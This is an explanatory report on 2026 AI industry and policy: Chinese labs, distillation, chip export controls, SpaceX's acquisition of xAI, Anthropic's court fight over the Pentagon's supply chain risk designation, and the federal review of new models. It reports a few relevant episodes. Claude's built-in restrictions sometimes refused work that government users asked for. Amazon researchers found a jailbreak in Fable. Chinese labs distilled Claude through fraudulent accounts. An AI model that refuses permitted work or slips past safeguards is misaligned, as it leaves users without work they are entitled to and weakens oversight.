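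Chinese labs can also win users without the best model, because users can often download the labs' models and run them on their own machines. In July 2026 an OpenAI test system broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use an American model to help investigate, but the leading ones refused requests that looked like hacking. According to Cain, the team used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead.

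### The dispute over distillation

Another possible explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A lab might send an American model thousands of programming problems, keep the answers that work, and train its own model on them. This can save a lot of research and human labour. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, though it isn't generally illegal.

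In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

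Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI companies. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, though some AI-written text from the web had probably entered its training data.

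Anthropic's numbers suggest that distillation is useful but not enough to build a whole model. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, together they would contain 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 450 times as many. A lab could still learn a lot from the exchanges about programming or using software tools, where a small number of good examples can be very valuable. The accusations cover only the accounts that Anthropic detected.

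Outsiders can't yet settle the question by watching what happens when American labs block the accounts, because the US government is tightening the chip rules at the same time and either change could explain a wider gap.

### Do the controls protect American companies?

US chip export controls have probably helped the American labs keep their lead. They did not create it, since the first ones came less than eight weeks before ChatGPT. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Even the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong have about seven times the computing power of Horinger.

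Nvidia bears most of the cost. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter in mid-2025, and it sold none of the chips in China. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, does not expect total revenue to suffer because other customers are waiting for its newest chips. As long as they are, Nvidia can sell them the chips that China can't buy, and American labs face less competition for supplies.

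Huang's main argument against the controls was that, in the longer term, Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, whose products improve as more people use them. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues that Chinese chips had already taken over the market by the time the H200 arrived. The Chinese government also wants Chinese chips to dominate the market, so Nvidia might not recover many of its sales if Washington lifted the controls. So far Huawei has not threatened Nvidia outside China. It has postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

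For now, the controls seem to protect the labs more than they damage Nvidia, which gives the labs a commercial reason to support them. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The argument may be right, but Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs and needs the same scarce chips.

The US government charged a 25% tariff on H200s that passed through the United States on their way to China. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff would have raised about $600 million on the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales. The power to grant licences matters more, because it lets officials open or close a large market for Nvidia within weeks. They can also apply the same export law to AI models, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026.

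## SpaceX: a government contractor that owns an AI lab

SpaceX owes more to government contracts than any other company that owns a frontier lab. NASA began paying it in 2006 to develop a cargo spacecraft, and the US government still provides about a fifth of its revenue. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, the lab its chief executive, Elon Musk, had founded three years earlier. Public money therefore helped build the company that now finances xAI, although very little of it went to the lab itself.

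### How NASA paid SpaceX

NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010 and needed a new way to supply the International Space Station. Without the Shuttle, it would be about 40 tonnes short of cargo capacity over the following five years, according to GAO's *Commercial Partners Are Making Progress, but Face Aggressive Schedules* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors. NASA set aside $500 million to help private companies develop spacecraft for the job. In August 2006 SpaceX, then four years old and with fewer than 100 employees, won an agreement worth up to $278 million.

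In earlier programmes NASA had usually paid a contractor's full development costs plus a fee, so taxpayers bore any overrun. This time it paid fixed sums for results. Hackler (2014) describes the system in *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, a history published by NASA. SpaceX's agreement listed 22 milestones, such as a design review or a test flight, with an average payment of about $12.6 million. SpaceX had to fund and complete each one before NASA paid. If a $12 million milestone cost $15 million to reach, SpaceX lost $3 million, and if it cost $10 million, SpaceX kept $2 million.

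Some early milestones required SpaceX to show that it had raised its own share of the money, so NASA could end the agreement without spending much if private investors lost interest. Rocketplane Kistler, the other company NASA chose in 2006, failed to raise $500 million, and NASA ended its agreement with the company after paying $32 million of a possible $207 million.

SpaceX finished about two and a half years late, when its Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012. By then NASA had added $118 million for extra tests and other improvements. The government paid $396 million (47%) of the total cost, and SpaceX paid $454 million (53%). SpaceX's share may not all have come from investors, because the company already had income from customers, including NASA.

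In December 2008 NASA had signed a separate contract to buy 12 cargo deliveries from SpaceX for $1.6 billion, or about $133 million each. It paid for these in stages too, because rockets take years to build. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013) reports that NASA had paid $462 million under this contract by the end of September 2012, days before the first of the 12 flights. NASA was helping to finance SpaceX as well as buying from it. The auditors warned that paying for rockets before a successful demonstration flight was financially risky, but accepted that NASA urgently needed the deliveries.

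NASA seems to have got good value. Using its own cost model, it estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in NASA's usual way would have cost between $443 million and about $4 billion. Hackler puts the actual cost at about $400 million, and a document from the Democrats on the House Science Committee gives a NASA-verified figure of $300 million.

NASA took no shares, and SpaceX kept nearly all the rights to its technology. Mazzucato would probably object that even a 1% stake, if NASA had kept it undiluted until 2026, would have been worth about $10 billion. But NASA did get a service it needed, which the Department of Energy did not get from Tesla.

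### Would SpaceX have survived without NASA?

Musk has agreed that NASA saved the company. SpaceX's first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit on 28 September 2008. *Why SpaceX's Elon Musk Says 2008 Was His 'Worst Year' Ever* quotes him as later saying, "We were running on fumes at that point." NASA awarded the cargo contract on 23 December. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, put it more mildly, telling NASA's historians that without the agency's support the company would probably be "limping instead of running". Musk and Shotwell both had some reason to flatter NASA, an important customer.

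Private investors might have kept SpaceX going for a while. Musk had put in about $100 million of his own money, and the venture capital firm Founders Fund invested $20 million in August 2008, after the third failure. But SpaceX eventually needed $454 million for its share of the cost of Falcon 9 and Dragon, and the financial crisis was making investors cautious.

Rocketplane Kistler's experience suggests that SpaceX would have found it hard to raise the rest without a promised customer. Kistler's managers mainly blamed their failure on NASA's refusal to guarantee that it would buy any deliveries. Investors saw no other reliable buyer, so NASA's development money did not reassure them. The comparison is imperfect, because Kistler had already gone through bankruptcy with more than $600 million of debt. But it had completed 75% of its vehicle's hardware by 2004 and still couldn't raise the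 money to finish.

NASA's cargo needs also led SpaceX to skip a planned medium-sized rocket, Falcon 5, and go straight to the larger Falcon 9. Falcon 9 later launched the satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. Without the 2008 contract, SpaceX might have survived as a small launch company or under new owners, but it probably would not have had Falcon 9 flying by 2010.

This doesn't mean officials had picked SpaceX as a future winner. In 2004 NASA planned to give Kistler a contract without competition, and Kistler lost it only because SpaceX protested. NASA also turned down SpaceX's bids for more development money in 2007 and 2009.

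### How xAI joined SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and financed it privately. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December from investors including Nvidia and state funds from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi. In March 2025 it bought Musk's social network, X, for $33 billion in shares, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. In January 2026 xAI raised $20 billion more, including $2 billion from Tesla, which Musk also runs.

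SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, paying entirely in shares. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and that each xAI share was exchanged for 0.1433 SpaceX shares. xAI's owners therefore received about 20% of the combined company.

Musk controlled both companies, so independent owners did not negotiate these prices. Still, the prices were not obviously unfair to SpaceX's other shareholders. *Elon Musk merges SpaceX and xAI in USD 1.25 trillion deal* (Singh, 2026) reports that investors had recently valued SpaceX at about $800 billion and xAI at $230 billion. At those valuations, xAI's owners would have received about 22% of the combined company. It is unclear whether xAI was worth $230 billion, since SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025.

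Musk's stated reason for the merger was that AI will eventually need data centres in orbit. "In the long term, space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale," he said, as quoted in ICT Business' *Musk Consolidates Assets; SpaceX Acquires xAI*. That plan is still a long way off. SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it would need far more AI chips than it can currently get. More immediately, the merger let xAI draw on SpaceX's money, as *xAI Blasts Off* also points out.

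### What moved between the companies

SpaceX now spends much more on AI than on rockets and satellites. The 2025 figures below come from Tunguz, an investor who summarised the prospectus, and the figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from ICT Business. The 2025 operating results are calculated from the profit margins Tunguz gives.

| Business | Revenue, 2025 | Operating result, 2025 | Capital expenditure, 2025 | Capital expenditure, April to June 2026 |
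|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion profit | $4.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Rockets and spacecraft | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $3.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| AI and X | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion | $15.8 billion |

The 2025 figures treat SpaceX and xAI as if they had already merged, but xAI was still separate, and its own investors and lenders paid for most of that year's AI spending. Since the merger, SpaceX has had to fund the AI spending. Its capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026 was more than three times Starlink's operating profit for the whole of 2025, and 86% of it went to AI.

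Starlink can't fund spending on that scale, so SpaceX has turned to investors. It set out to raise $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026. Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (2026) reports that it raised another $25 billion from bonds. The two sums total about 250 times what NASA paid towards Falcon 9 and Dragon.

In return for its shares, SpaceX got xAI's models and its Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. It rents some of their computing power to Anthropic, a rival lab. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower price for the first two months, according to a passage from the prospectus quoted in *SpaceX S-1*, an online discussion started by cachecow. That is $15 billion a year, almost four times what the US government paid SpaceX in 2025. Anthropic therefore gets some of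 its computing power from a company that depends on the government's goodwill.

### How much public money reached the lab

xAI received very little direct public support. In July 2025 it won one of the Pentagon's AI contracts, worth up to $200 million. That is about 1% of what SpaceX spent on AI infrastructure in a single quarter a year later. The first Colossus site gets some of its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, but pays for it.

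Some public money may have reached xAI through SpaceX. Before SpaceX bought the lab, about a quarter of its revenue came from the government. If its $2 billion investment in xAI came evenly from all its revenue, about $500 million would trace back to taxpayers. But SpaceX had earned that money by launching satellites and carrying astronauts, so it wasn't a government subsidy to xAI. Musk's companies have received at least $38 billion of government support, according to a Washington Post estimate cited by Michigan Public (2025), but that total also includes payments for work as well as loans and subsidies.

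Public money helped xAI more indirectly than directly, because it helped SpaceX become valuable enough to buy the lab and keep funding it. xAI had just raised $20 billion and would probably have survived on its own for some time, but it is less clear how it could have gone on to spend $15.8 billion in one quarter.

### What each side needs from the other

The US government provided 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion. The share was 24.2% in 2024 and 25.2% in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). No other customer provided more than 10%. All these figures include the revenue of xAI and X in SpaceX's total. Without the AI business, the 2025 share would be about 25%.

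The share may fall further in 2026 because AI revenue is growing quickly. But the government is still buying more. XTB's *SpaceX shares drop 6% after earnings* lists over $6 billion of new multi-year contracts for Starshield, the government version of Starlink.

SpaceX could probably survive losing its government contracts, but not its licences. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses its commercial launches, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides which radio frequencies its satellites may use in the United States. Starlink satellites last only about five years, so a long launch ban would eventually shut down SpaceX's most profitable business. The company also needs security clearances for classified work and local permits for the gas turbines that power its data centres.

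The government depends on SpaceX because it has few alternatives. In June 2025 the company's Crew Dragon was the only American vehicle that could carry astronauts to the space station, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Threatens to Decommission Dragon Amid Feud with Trump* (2025) explains. NASA was also relying on SpaceX for its next Moon landing. The military expected the company to fly more than two dozen national security launches over the next few years, according to Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025).

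### The dispute of June 2025

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel over a tax and spending bill, President Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies to save money. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin taking Dragon out of service. The Associated Press' *Musk’s threat to decommission Dragon space capsule would leave NASA dependent* (2025) pointed out that this would have left NASA dependent on Russia to reach the station. Within hours, after a stranger on X advised both men to cool off, Musk replied "Good advice" and withdrew the threat, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceX could begin 'decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft'* (2025).

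The White House took longer to back down. It ordered the Defense Department and NASA to collect information on SpaceX's contracts, worth roughly $22 billion according to Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*. The review mainly confirmed how much both agencies needed the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in MEAWW's *Trump's effort to cancel Elon Musk's contracts fails* (2025).

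The law protected SpaceX somewhat, but probably less than the lack of other suppliers did. Legal experts told Bloomberg (2025) that a president can't simply revoke contracts, because agencies have to follow set procedures and the company can go to court. But SpaceX warned in its prospectus that agencies may end its contracts for their own convenience, without showing that it did anything wrong.

Trump also had ways to hurt Musk that would do the government much less harm. Days before the quarrel, the White House had withdrawn its nomination of Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk, to run NASA, though Trump nominated Isaacman again that autumn. The Washington Post reported that officials had urged SpaceX's competitors to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster. If those rivals succeed, the government will need SpaceX less. SpaceX would struggle to replace the US government as a customer, partly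 because, as it acknowledged to investors, foreign governments may see it as too close to the American military.

The government depends less on xAI's chatbot, Grok, than on SpaceX's rockets, because rival labs offer close substitutes for Grok. When xAI was independent, it had little government business to lose. SpaceX has almost $4 billion of it a year, so officials who disliked something xAI did could now threaten SpaceX's contracts or delay its licences. Other shareholders could do little to keep the businesses separate, because Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the public offering, according to the prospectus.

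## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

SpaceX came through its quarrel with President Trump because the government had no replacement for it, but Anthropic was easier to replace. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it bars the supplier's products from specified government work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the designation under two different laws.

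### A contract worth up to $200 million

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon owed a lab money only as it ordered work. When it announced OpenAI's agreement, for example, it committed just under $2 million, or about 1% of the maximum.

Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year if the Pentagon had spent the full amount evenly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) put the company's annual revenue rate at almost $20 billion in March 2026, so the contract would have provided about 0.5% of its revenue. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors the month before, 150 times the contract's maximum value.

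The Pentagon's approval was worth more to Anthropic than the contract. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg. Contractors such as Palantir had built Claude into their own products, so Anthropic also earned defence revenue from them.

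### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its terms for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough to control them.

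In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon argued that Congress and military commanders, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. A government lawyer later told judges that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

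Two incidents had made officials more suspicious. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

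Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, and the company could not have enforced them during an operation. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of the model. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

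Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Hegseth's order could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell services to the military and supply most of the computing that Anthropic runs on. If they had obeyed the order as written, Anthropic could have lost the ability to serve its customers. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to issue the order, but they wouldn't agree to a court order against it.

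The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations the next day. Anthropic received them on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon then gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Bloomberg reported on 6 March that American forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran, and quoted the Georgetown researcher Lauren Kahn, who expected its removal to be "painful for all involved".

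### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth used two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Both allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier, even as a subcontractor, from certain purchases if it finds that milder measures are not reasonably available. Section 3252 applies to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command troops. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers a wider range of information technology.

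| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passed it in | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a system |
| Where a company can challenge it | Ordinary federal trial courts | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
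| Outcome for Anthropic so far | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Neither law gives the Pentagon power over what its contractors buy for their other customers. Microsoft concluded within days that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

Anthropic had to bring its challenge in two courts because of these rules. On 9 March it sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The same day it asked the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, to review the designation under section 4713.

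### Judge Lin's rulings

In the San Francisco case, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government's actions until she could reach a decision. The injunction took effect on 2 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Under it, the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still move to another supplier by lawful means.

Lin's final ruling on 27 August went against the government on nearly every claim. She first considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

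The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years with no recorded concern, and officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the newspapers. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". In his assessment, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

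Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She reasoned that an adversary who subverts a system acts covertly, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon's own rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it relied on one from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the discussion of milder measures that the law required.

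The government's explanation had changed during the case as well. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down in the middle of an operation. After the company showed that it couldn't, the government argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case rested only on its distrust of Anthropic.

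Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the rest of the ruling.

### The appeals court disagrees

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the beginning. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the danger of interfering with military purchases during a war. They described the threat to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

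On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implied bad intentions because it ended a list that included sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave it a neutral meaning. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court.

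Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and can train a new version to refuse a task, which would deny the Pentagon a function it wants. Under the definitions above, Anthropic's motives therefore don't matter, though the majority accepted that they were noble.

Anthropic's best factual defence was that it had no back door into models already in use. The majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train. It also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had given less weight to one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

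The majority found no retaliation either. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and would not have done so merely because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice, because Anthropic had later received the Pentagon's evidence and responded to it without changing Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had passed section 4713 to stop deception and sabotage, and that the words around "manipulate" supported that reading. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces its own terms commits neither. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

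The two rulings can both stand. Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, whose definition is narrower. Anthropic has won against one designation but is still excluded under the other. After one of Lin's rulings, Michael posted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

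On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

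### What the other labs accepted

Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Hours after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to provide AI for classified work.

OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement also reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The weapons limit applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also planned to run its models only in the cloud, use its own safety software and keep cleared employees involved. Press reports also describe "any lawful use" terms for xAI and Google.

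The companies differed mainly over what would happen if the law allowed something they opposed. Anthropic wanted a contractual right to refuse, while OpenAI relied more on existing law and its own technical controls. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff, and later apologised for the memo's tone. OpenAI's safety software could in principle interfere with a military task more directly than Anthropic's contract could, so it is harder to explain the Pentagon's choice by reliability alone.

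Some OpenAI and Google employees filed briefs in a personal capacity to support Anthropic. But their employers gave the Pentagon an alternative, so Anthropic's refusal may have made little difference to what the military can do.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The contract itself was a minor loss, if Anthropic lost it at all. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued before Lin that it had not yet terminated any of the company's federal contracts.

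The larger danger was losing other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the full set of bans returned, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026.

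Reuters reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions already, but the figures in Lin's ruling are forecasts of what it would lose without her injunction. Even a $2 billion loss would have been about a tenth of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in March. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its sales, so nearly all of the loss would have come from private companies that wanted to keep their own government work.

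The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the designation, and it did more than double between February and May 2026. Lin replied that the injunction had protected the company. That is a fair answer for the wider bans, since nobody has seen what they would do if they lasted. But the appeals court never suspended the section 4713 designation, and Anthropic more than tripled its revenue rate between March and the third quarter while it was in force, so the company can evidently survive without the Pentagon.

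It might have grown faster still, but customers who quietly chose another supplier don't appear in court filings.

### A choice of supplier or a punishment?

A military has good reasons to avoid a supplier that might restrict its work. An elected government is more accountable for the use of force than a company is. Commanders also need to know before an operation what their tools will do, and tests can't reveal everything about a large AI model. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg.

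But the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without designating Anthropic, as the company's lawyer told the judges and Lin confirmed. The government's best reply concerns subcontractors, because Claude was inside other companies' products. The majority thought a "clean break" was reasonable because checking every use would have been slow and expensive. Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules also have ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his assessment.

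The need for reliable suppliers can therefore justify some exclusion of Claude from military systems, though perhaps not a formal finding that Anthropic threatened national security. It can't justify Hegseth's order to contractors, which would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write advertisements. Trump's ban also covered agencies that had nothing to do with weapons, such as the housing finance regulator.

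The government's later behaviour is also hard to explain if it really feared sabotage by Anthropic. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, its new and most capable model, which had strong cybersecurity skills. Its executives also talked with the White House about working together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using the model.

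The majority reasonably pointed to the timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term, which suggests the refusal started the dispute. The evidence that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic is stronger for the bans they announced on social media than for the narrower designation that survived.

If the decision stands, the Pentagon can use section 4713 against any technology supplier whose restrictions it considers unreasonable. OpenAI could face the same choice if officials decided that its safety software blocked too much. The threat matters more to companies that sell more to the government in other areas. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had little federal revenue to lose, whereas SpaceX would risk much more by defending similar limits on xAI's models.

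## The 2026 order that withdrew Anthropic's models, and government review of new ones

Anthropic could manage without the Pentagon, which bought very little from it, but export controls can affect every customer a lab has. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline for about 19 days. Two weeks after the Commerce order, OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request. President Trump had just signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

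### A voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after months of worry about Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic at first gave it only to 12 American organisations, and then to about 40 more, so they could fix their systems before hackers had similar tools.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding, through classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. Section 3(c) rules out using any of this as authority for a mandatory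 licence.

Trump had cancelled an earlier signing in May. According to PBS, he told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The earlier plan reportedly set a 90-day review period.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when partners get the model, not when the public does, and that the order doesn't limit how long partners may have it to themselves. Suppose a lab gives a model to the government on 1 March and to partners on 31 March. If the partners have it alone for 13 days, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the public gets it 43 days after the government. That is about a third of the four months by which Google trailed OpenAI in late 2024.

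### Four days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had much stronger safeguards against hacking. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, tested Fable and found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon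 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source, they told the company at 1 p.m. that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not comply, and the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

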